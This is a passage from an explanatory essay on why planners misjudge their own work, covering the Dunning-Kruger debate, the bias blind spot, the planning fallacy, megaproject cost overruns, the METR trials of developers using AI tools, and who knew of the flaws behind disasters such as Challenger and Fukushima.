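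Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with other students. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than 12 percent of their peers but thought they had done better than 62 percent. The best students placed themselves too low. To find out why, Kruger and Dunning ran two follow-up studies. In the first, the weakest and strongest students marked other people's grammar tests. The strongest saw that the others had done worse and raised their estimates of themselves, but the weakest did not lower theirs. In the second, a short lesson in logic made weak students better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and their opinion of their own ability fell.

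The gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles is the least convincing part of the evidence. If nobody had any idea how they did, and everybody guessed a little above the middle, at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overrate themselves by 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 87th, would underrate themselves by 25. The graph would look much like the published one, even though the weak students knew no less about their performance than the strong ones. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this objection in 2002, attributing the pattern to people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, combined with regression to the mean.

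Kruger and Dunning replied that unreliable tests account for only part of the gap. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski applied methods designed to avoid the problem to 929 people who had taken an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence. They found little sign that people with low scores judged themselves less accurately, and called the effect mostly a statistical artefact.

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) modelled a sensible person who estimates their score by combining the score they expected with their impression of whether each answer was right. Moore and Healy's account of hard and easy quizzes works in much the same way. This combination alone produces the familiar graph, because expectations pull everyone's estimate towards the middle.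 Jansen and colleagues compared a version of the model in which everyone is equally good at sensing whether an answer is right with one in which people who do worse on the test are also worse at sensing it. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with thousands of people, and the second version fitted better.

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, Robert McIntosh and colleagues (2022) had people solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence in each answer. Poor performers had less information about which of their answers were right, but they used it as efficiently as good performers did, and they were less confident overall. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the classic graph comes from regression and that the double burden does not exist.

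The results of the 2025 survey of tournament chess players are harder to explain by regression to the mean, because the strongest players judged themselves about right rather than too low.

Jansen's and McIntosh's teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They agree that weaker performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but disagree about whether weaker performers also have some other defect in self-knowledge. A planner doesn't need to settle this, because being unable to tell a good answer from a bad one is enough to make a check fail. Skilled planners can miss flaws too. The planner in the hundred-part plan knows her business in 80 of the 100 areas and still misses two thirds of the flaws in her plan.

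### The bias blind spot

An expert with gaps in her knowledge could still protect herself by assuming that she has them and asking for help. People are not very inclined to do this, at least when the fault is bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) described several biases to people, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and asked how much each one affected them and how much it affected others. Students rated themselves as less biased than the average American and their own classmates. Travellers at an airport rated themselves as less biased than other travellers.

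Any one of these people may have been less biased than average, but they can't all have been. In a follow-up, people rated themselves on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. Pronin and colleagues then explained that people tend to do this, and asked those who had done it how accurate their ratings were. Only 24 percent accepted that the bias might have affected them, while 63 percent said their ratings were accurate and 13 percent thought they had been too modest.

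Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, and in others by watching what they do. But a bias seldom shows up in a person's own thoughts. Someone who leans towards knocking through the wall hears the electrician's remarks as encouraging, and doesn't notice that this preference shaped how they heard them. The entrepreneurs who judged the laundry additive could not see their own bias either.

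Intelligence doesn't help people see their own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich gave 482 students classic reasoning problems and asked how likely they and other students were to make the typical mistake on each. On most problems, the students thought others were more likely to go wrong than they were. This gap was, if anything, slightly larger among students who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found no clear link between the gap and intelligence. Only one of the 661 adults in their data admitted to being more biased than average, and people who saw themselves as much less biased than others paid less attention to advice.

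The finding that people rate themselves as less biased than others has replicated well. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated parts of the original work in three preregistered experiments with 969 people in total and found a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The original study had suggested that people rate themselves more favorably than others on biases but not on ordinary failings such as procrastination. In the replication, they did so on ordinary failings too, though by a smaller margin.

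West and colleagues found that students without a blind spot, who admitted to their own biases, fell for the reasoning problems as often as everyone else. A family that agrees it is probably wrong about something may be readier to let a surveyor in, but if it only reads through the two sheets again, it will still miss the tiles.

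## Why projects take longer and cost more than planned

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to expect their own task to go better than similar tasks have gone, even though they know how those tasks went. A family commits it when it allows six weeks for its kitchen renovation despite knowing that most kitchen renovations on its street ran late. Researchers therefore distinguish the fallacy, as in *Backward planning*, from the broader habit of underestimating how long things take. A family that didn't know about the other delays might make the same estimate, but only because it lacked information.

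### Thirty-seven theses

The classic evidence comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were near the end of their honours theses, and asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand in their thesis. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as possible, and the date if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

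| | Best guess | If all went well | If all went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days, on average | 33.9 | 27.4 | 48.6 |
| Actual days, on average | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Students who finished by the date they gave | 29.7% | 10.8% | 48.7% |

More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer than the table shows.

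Students who expected to take longer than others usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions put students in roughly the right order but got the dates wrong. Asking for the worst case moved the average prediction closer to the actual average without making individual predictions more accurate. The best guesses missed by 22.6 days on average and the worst-case dates by 23.2, because some students now overestimated how long they would take.

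In a second study, students predicted when they would finish one piece of school work and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle. They expected to finish the school work in 5.8 days and took 10.7, and expected to finish the other task in 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 74 percent sure of their predictions for the school work and 70 percent sure for the other task, but only 37 and 43 percent finished in time. Students who knew the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic, so the others were probably not just trying to look efficient.

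Deadlines affected these students more than their plans did. Those with a deadline had 12.9 days on average, expected to need 5.9 and took 11.0. They faced very little penalty for missing their own predictions, which limits how far the findings apply to planners who have signed a contract.

### What they thought about, and what they ignored

Buehler and his colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for finishing it, such as which evening they would start, and 3 percent were about what might get in the way. Another 7 percent were about past assignments, mostly ones that had gone well. When the students had to explain a time they had been late, they gave causes more temporary and more specific to that task than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. A student who blames a past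 delay on a broken laptop would probably see no reason to allow extra time for the next assignment.

Reminding people of their record did not fix this when the researchers tried it with 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. A control group predicted when they would finish. Another group first recalled when they usually finished such assignments, which was about a day before the deadline, and were told to keep that in mind. They still predicted that they would finish about as early as the control group did, and their predictions were too optimistic by a day.

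A last group recalled their record and also worked out the date on which they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, then wrote a plausible story in which that happened. On average they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Sixty percent finished by their predicted time, against 38 percent of those who had only recalled their record and 29 percent of the control group.

Optimistic and pessimistic errors now balanced out, but the predictions still missed by 1.9 days on average, about the same as in the other groups. It is also unclear whether drawing on past experience caused the change, because no students wrote a pessimistic story without referring to the past. If the students had predicted their usual finishing time, they would have been too pessimistic, because they finished this exercise earlier than they remembered finishing others.

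Finally, 123 other students each read about one member of the control group and predicted when that person would finish. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days and the control group had predicted 5.5, while the actual time was 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past record while predicting, but only 2 percent of the control group mentioned their own. Observers were also much more likely to think of obstacles. But their predictions were at least as far off in the other direction, so a neighbour would probably predict a later finish for the kitchen than the family would, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

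### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman explained the difference with a story about himself, which he retold in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, what had happened to other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years, or any that had taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average.

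The team carried on anyway. It took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted the book never used it.

The first estimates came from the inside view. The members looked at the chapters they had written, imagined writing the rest and added some time for trouble. Fox's second answer came from the outside view. He set the chapters aside and considered how such projects usually end. He already had the knowledge for both views when he wrote his first estimate, which was in the same range as everyone else's. The record of the other teams was a retrievable unknown until Kahneman asked about it.

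An outside view also allows for surprises that nobody can predict. The seven to ten years included the time other teams had lost to illnesses, quarrels and changes of minister, so Fox didn't need to predict which of these would happen next. Reference class forecasting is a formal procedure for taking an outside view. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* simply advises asking how long similar projects took "without considering any of the special properties of this project".

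That goes too far, because the thesis students' predictions contained a lot of information about which of them would finish sooner, and it all came from special properties. It is also hard to decide which projects are similar. If only two of the ten households on the family's street removed a wall, the family can compare its kitchen with all ten, most of which differ from its own, or with those two, which are too few to tell it much. Kahneman's story is weak evidence of how well the method works in general, since it is one case, told by the man who named the fallacy, with figures that Fox produced from memory.

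### Perhaps people misremember

The psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie offered a different explanation in 2005. They proposed that people may consult their past experience but remember tasks as having taken less time than they did. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation*, found similar errors in people's estimates of past and future durations. Experience with a task and a delay before estimating affected both kinds of estimate in the same way. When a task was new to people, so that they had no faulty memory of it to draw on, they did not underestimate how long it would take.

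If memory is at fault, correct information should help. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (*Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, 2008) told people how long a task had really taken them or others, and predictions improved in all three experiments. This is a better result than in the computer exercise, where recalling the past changed at most the average.

The two accounts are partly about different things. Roy and Christenfeld studied how long people spend working on a task, whereas the Waterloo students predicted the date they would finish. The computer exercise took an hour and the students finished it about a week later, so misremembering the hour can't explain an error of a day or more. They also remembered being late and, if anything, exaggerated it. Forgetting that the last floor took three days can explain why a tiler says the next one needs two, but not why he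 starts a fortnight late.

Whether people underestimate a task also depends on its length. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) used tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those shorter than about two minutes and underestimate longer ones. People who are unsure and guess close to a typical duration would make the same errors. Suppose a builder's typical job takes 10 hours, and she predicts each job by averaging that figure with her hunch, which happens to be right. She will predict 6 hours for a 2-hour job and 25 for a 40-hour job, so she would seem optimistic to someone who looked only at her large jobs.

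People mostly make plans for large jobs, so planners will mostly see underestimates, whatever their cause. Overestimates are common for very short tasks and, in the Waterloo study, for other people's tasks.

The way a request is worded can also make an estimate too low. Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen reviewed research on time predictions from psychology and engineering in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012). In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, they asked some software professionals how much work a job would need, and others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question produced much lower estimates for the same work. Further experiments suggested that the number of hours acted as an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little. A builder asked "Can you do it in six weeks?" may therefore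 give a lower estimate than one asked how long the job will take.

The British Psychological Society describes research by Buehler and others in which people made more optimistic estimates as a group than alone, because in a group they thought more about their skills and their team-mates' abilities.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, software developers misjudged their own speed both before and after doing the work. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. A random draw then decided whether they could use the tools on each task.

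Programmers in one study expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20 percent. AI had actually made the tasks take 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. At that rate, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, while the programmers would have believed it took about 80.

No programmer did the same task twice, so each had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings of some of the work may help explain why they guessed wrong. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the tools, checking the tools' output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel shorter. Like the thesis students, they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

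Outside experts did worse. The researchers offered 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists more money for accurate answers, and the two groups predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent. Some earlier experiments had found savings of 21 and 56 percent, so the experts may well have been taking an outside view. But many of those experiments had used artificial or self-contained tasks, which are a poor comparison for work on a million lines of code that the programmer already knows well.

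The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025 and to people in that position. In a second trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, AI seemed to save time. The estimated saving was 18 percent for ten developers from the first study and 4 percent for new recruits, though both margins of error included zero. METR considers these figures too low to trust, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

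It is therefore hard to know how wrong developers are now. In a survey of 349 technical workers published that May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overreacted to their own finding.

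### How far over the large projects go

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford and Copenhagen, has the largest collection of evidence on big projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects in 126 countries, excluding inflation, with the estimate used in the final decision to go ahead. Ten of the 23 project types are shown below.

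| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
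| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Of the 11,011 projects, 5,596 (51 percent) cost more than their estimate. The average overrun across all the projects was still about 52 percent, so a minority with very large overruns must account for most of the excess.

IT is the clearest case. *Why large projects fail*, by Friedemann, reproduces extracts from Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. According to the extracts, 18 percent of IT projects ran more than 50 percent over budget, and their average overrun was 447 percent. If all the other projects had come in on budget, the average overrun for IT would be about 80 percent. It is 73 percent, so the others must have come in roughly 10 percent under budget on average. A manager who has run five IT projects without trouble may therefore have learned very little about the risk of the sixth.

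Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues fitted a curve known as a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects in the tail that cost more than *k* times the point where the tail begins is

share = *k*^(−α)

A smaller α means a fatter tail. They found an α of 2.63 for solar, wind, power lines and pipelines together, and 0.97 for the other 19 types together. At 2.63, 16 percent of the projects in the tail cost more than twice the tail's starting point, and about one in 430 cost more than ten times as much. At 0.97, the shares are 51 percent and one in nine.

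When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. The average overrun keeps jumping as researchers add more projects, because an occasional project outweighs hundreds of others. Real projects have finite costs because funders eventually stop paying, and the exact value of α is somewhat uncertain. Half of the projects in the "other" group are IT projects, which may account for most of that group's extreme overruns. The four project types with the thin tail also had the lowest average overruns. The researchers classed these types as naturally modular, meaning built from repeated standard parts, after seeing that ranking, so the modular group was almost certain to show low overruns.

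*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) explains the fat tail of cost overruns by the way parts of a system depend on each other. Its simulation of IT systems, in which a fault in one component could set off faults in others, produced the same kind of tail. Chain reactions could therefore be the cause, but the simulation does not show that they are.

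A planner who sets aside a modest reserve will have enough for most projects but far too little for those that go badly. Eurotunnel, the company behind the tunnel between Britain and France, told its first investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), construction cost 80 percent more than planned, and financing cost 140 percent more.

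The Olympic Games are the most consistent example of cost overruns. Every one of the 23 Games listed in *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), counting an estimate for Paris 2024, cost more than its budget. The average overrun was 159 percent, and overruns ranged from 2 percent for Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018 to 720 percent for Montreal in 1976. Montreal's mayor had said that the Games "can no more have a deficit than a man can have a baby". The city took 30 years to pay off the debt, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024). Host cities can seldom postpone the opening ceremony, so they have to spend more to fix problems that other builders could handle by finishing late.

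### Optimism, lies or bad luck

Many projects overrun, and there are three competing explanations. Planners may sincerely expect too much, as the students did. They may know the real figure and hide it, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval. Or they may have made a fair estimate of a project that later changed or ran into trouble.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013, first published in 2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl argued that lying explains the low estimates. They studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that nine out of ten cost more than estimated, with average overruns of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. The researchers reasoned that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and that honest forecasters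 would learn from their mistakes, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years.

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who admitted that for civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

But the statistical argument for lying is weaker than it looks. People can fail to learn from their errors without lying. The Waterloo students knew they were usually late and gained nothing by pretending otherwise, and tournament chess players go on overrating themselves after years of exact feedback. Honest estimates can also err mostly in one direction. Suppose three honest builders bid for the family's kitchen, which will cost $30,000. Their errors are random and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $6,000, and the family picks the cheapest bid. The lowest of three such bids will average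 about $25,000, so the family should expect to pay 20 percent more than the bid it accepted, even though no builder was optimistic or dishonest. A government choosing among a dozen proposed railways faces the same problem on a larger scale.

Overruns can also arise when planners use the most likely figure as their estimate. If a kitchen has an 80 percent chance of costing $30,000 and a 20 percent chance of costing $60,000, the most likely cost is $30,000 but the average is $36,000. This explanation fits quite well with the finding that about half of 11,011 projects stayed within budget while the average ran far over. It fits transport projects, which politicians approve, much less well, because nine out of ten went over budget.

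The best way to tell whether forecasters were optimistic or lying would be to compare their published estimates with their private ones, since optimists believe the figures they publish. Researchers rarely see private estimates, and without them, data on overruns can't show which explanation is right, however many projects the data cover.

### When the clock starts

In 2018, the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed Flyvbjerg's account. They objected that he had inferred deception from the size of the gap between estimated and final costs, without evidence of anyone's intentions. They also argued that he measured the gap from an early estimate, made before engineers had settled the design. Between that estimate and the signing of a contract, a town may ask for another station, or drilling may reveal soft ground. In their view, such changes and the need to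 redo faulty work explain much of the growth in costs.

*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average overrun of 16.5 percent, with underruns about as common as overruns. Most of the growth in cost came between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. Most projects cost less than the estimate at the start of construction, so measuring only from that point would make Dutch planners look slightly too cautious.

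Flyvbjerg replies that the earlier starting point is right because it shows whether the people who decided to build knew what the project would cost. A later baseline would also include the low bids that contractors make to win work. He seems right about how to judge decisions, but Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui seem right that this measure does not reveal motives. Costs could grow before construction because an honest planner turned a vague design into a detailed one, or because someone kept the figure low until the vote and then corrected it.

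Changes of scope don't fully excuse a low estimate. *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* acknowledges that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one first costed, and that the result may be much better than the original design. It still counts as an overrun if it cost more than the approved budget. If designs nearly always change, a planner can allow for changes without knowing what they will be. The family may not know at the start that it will want a larger window halfway through, but its neighbours could tell it that people usually want something changed.

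Small projects also go over budget. *Different Cost Performance* (2013), also on Dutch transport, found that small projects had the largest average overrun, 26 percent, when the groups were made equal in size. The difference between the groups could easily be chance. Very large projects accounted for almost half of all the extra money.

### Is it better not to know?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners' ignorance was often useful. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a "Hiding Hand" that conceals a project's difficulties from planners, who would never have started if they had known about them. Once committed, they find solutions they didn't know they were capable of, and the project turns out as well as they had hoped or better.

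Hirschman's leading example was a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan that depended on a nearby bamboo forest. After the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as some species do once in several decades. The flowering was an unknown unknown to the managers, who found bamboo elsewhere and began trying out faster-growing crops. By his account, the mill ended up with a more varied supply than it would have had without the flowering.

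Hirschman claimed that this pattern was typical. If so, benefits should usually rise to match the extra costs. Flyvbjerg compared planned and actual costs and benefits across a large set of projects and usually found the opposite. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this result in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), in which ignorance hides the costs and also inflates the expected benefits, much as the planning fallacy would. Across twelve urban rail projects with figures for both costs and traffic, costs averaged 40 percent above forecast and traffic averaged 48 percent below. A railway with both of those averages would cost about 2.7 times as much per passenger as forecast.

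Flyvbjerg also points out, in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), his reply to three critics, that the paper mill became a disastrous failure and that several other projects Hirschman had counted as successes failed shortly after he finished his study. Two of the critics agreed that Hirschman had too little evidence for his principle.

The test can miss benefits that nobody forecast, the kind that interested Hirschman most, because it measures benefits against planners' forecasts. The Sydney Opera House cost $102 million instead of $7 million and opened ten years late, and comparing its ticket sales with the 1957 plan would leave out most of what the city got for the money. But planners who underestimate a project's cost can't choose to get that kind of result. The same ignorance leads them to start projects that turn out like the paper mill, which are more common according to the available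 figures.

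## Who already knew about the flaw in four planning disasters

After a disaster, unlike after a late kitchen renovation, investigators collect memos and question witnesses, so they can often find out who knew about the flaw before it did any harm.

People inside the organisation knew about the flaw before two of the four disasters below. In another case, an engineering journal had described the cause seven years earlier. In the last case, nobody knew, as far as anyone can tell.

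### Known inside the organisation: Challenger and Fukushima

On the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger*. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Each of its two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the cases. The second ring was a backup in case the first let hot gas through. The plan depended on at least one ring holding in every joint, but in one joint both failed.

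The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected the pressure inside the rocket to close the gap that the rings had to fill, but a test that year showed the gap opening instead. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause much trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, disagreed and wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos objecting to the design, and his branch chief signed them in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Thiokol apparently never received copies.

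In 1982 NASA accepted that the backup ring might not work once pressure had built up. It reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, then waived its own rule requiring one. Several managers involved told the Commission that they had continued to believe the joint had a backup in all but the worst cases.

Meanwhile, shuttles were coming back with burned rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could eat at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA kept flying because of that margin. It also raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and engineers at both Thiokol and NASA came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty that let hot gas reach the rings. The joints between cases showed damage on one of the first nine flights, before the change, and on six of the next 15.

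The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the process by which departures from a norm become ingrained in an organisation. At NASA this happened gradually. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, engineers looked for the cause, made a repair and calculated that there was still a safety margin. The next shuttle landed safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation, and they came to expect the damage. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

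In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the analysis and the safe landings had convinced engineers and managers that the shuttle was safe to fly. But a safe landing with a burned ring showed both that the ring had held and that gas had reached a place it was never meant to reach.

The cold brought the disagreement into the open. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to fly with the rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. On that flight, a lot of soot had got past the main rings. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought cold rubber would seal more slowly, and later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. NASA's managers asked for figures and he had none. Somebody pointed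 out that soot had also got past a ring at 75 degrees. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it.

Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately for half an hour. According to Boisjoly, a senior vice president told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Lund later explained that contractors normally had to prove they were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Stanley Reinartz, the NASA manager who could have passed the dispute up to the officials responsible for the launch, testified that he had decided not to.

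The Presidential Commission concluded that those officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. Vaughan's account makes this less certain, because people who have learned to see burned rings as normal may not be alarmed by reports of more. The Commission's evidence partly supports both views. In March 1984, officials at the top-level review heard about burned rings and approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". But nobody told the officials deciding on the Challenger launch that the contractor's engineers opposed it.

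At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, the organisation knew of the flaw from a figure in a study. The station could withstand tsunami waves of 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011 waves of more than 14 metres struck it, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures reported by The Journal, an Irish news site. The station lost power, and its staff worked in darkness with almost no instruments. Three reactors melted down.

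A 2008 study by TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima station, found that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could hit it. TEPCO told the regulator about the finding four days before the tsunami struck, according to *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)*, a campaign group's report whose title means "lessons of Fukushima". International Business Times quotes the IAEA's finding that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to its higher estimates, and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly. The IAEA partly blamed a decades-old belief in Japan that the plants' design was robust enough to protect them.

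An estimate in a study is weaker evidence than a burned ring, and TEPCO's managers may have doubted it. But if they did, the height of the wave was a known unknown, which is a reason to take cheap precautions, such as putting a spare generator on higher ground, while finding out more. After the accident, an IAEA mission concluded that the station had had too few layers of protection against a tsunami, so if the estimated height was too low, a wave could disable much of the station at once.

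### Known in a journal: the Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a footbridge across the Thames in London. The engineers Arup, the architects Foster and Partners and a sculptor won a competition with more than 200 entries to design it. According to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*, perhaps 100,000 people came to cross it on its opening day, 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 on the bridge at a time. It swayed sideways so much that people had trouble keeping their balance, and it closed two days later.

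A walker pushes slightly to the left with one foot and slightly to the right with the other. In a crowd on a steady deck, these pushes largely cancel out. If the deck begins to sway, people adjust their steps, and more of their pushes go in the direction of the sway, which makes it larger. Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, explains that this happens only when a bridge has little damping, meaning that it absorbs vibration poorly. The engineers fixed the sway by adding damping.

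Newland also writes that the phenomenon was documented before the bridge opened but was not well known. Fujino and colleagues had published a paper in 1993 on people's steps synchronising with the sideways movement of a crowded footbridge. *Lateral Vibration on a Pedestrian Cable-Stayed Bridge* (2018) lists that paper among its references. The London engineers described their bridge's sideways movements as "unexpected" in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001), by Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues.

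This gap was probably common in the profession. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* reports that the sway was not caused by the bridge's unusual shape, and that many other bridges would move the same way under a similar crowd. Their designers could go a whole career without finding out, because few footbridges ever carry 2,000 people at once. An outside reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the drawings too.

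A designer who had read the 1993 paper would have known to ask about crowds, and could have tested the bridge with one before opening it. The paper would not have settled how the sway starts, which engineers still disagree about. According to *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*, some measurements on other bridges found no sign of people falling into step at the onset, and people's efforts to keep their balance may be enough to start the sway.

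### Known to nobody, perhaps: Castle Bravo

In March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium (forms of the element with different weights), and the designers assumed only one of them would react. The other also reacted and added to the blast.

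The larger explosion and bad weather spread fallout over more than 7,000 square miles, according to Atomic Archive's *"Bravo" Both Triumphs and Fails*. The fallout reached people living on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, who came home with radiation sickness.

It is hard to be sure that nobody knew, because weapons research was secret and a physicist elsewhere who understood the reaction might never have learned that it mattered. Even if nobody knew, the flaw could have been found. The designers knew that the heavier lithium was in the bomb and had a belief about what it would do. The flaw resembles the family's wall more than its asbestos, because a colleague reading the design could have pointed to the lithium and asked how they knew what it would do.

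### Why a group can know something and not use it

People at NASA had the knowledge that might have saved *Challenger*, but they did not all know the same things. In July 1985 the manager of the booster project placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. Three senior officials in the final review did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The certificates for *Challenger*'s last flight did not mention the O-rings.

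Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, which are decisions where the best option looks poor to each group member but clearly wins if they pool everything they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of the information was neutral.

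In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, a different two for each person. In some of these groups, every member also read all of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. In the rest, half the members read a version that favored B and half read one that favored C. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that the others might know things they didn't.

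| | Everyone read everything | Partial information, favouring B | Partial information, half favouring B and half C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached a decision | 18 | 21 | 17 |
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A afterwards | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Discussion made the choices slightly worse. Only seven of the 38 groups with partial information chose A, and in all seven at least two members had preferred A from the start.

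Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by counting heads. A fact that four people have read has four chances of coming up, and a fact that one person has read has one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each person mentions any given fact they have read with a probability of 0.3. A fact known to all four then comes up with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

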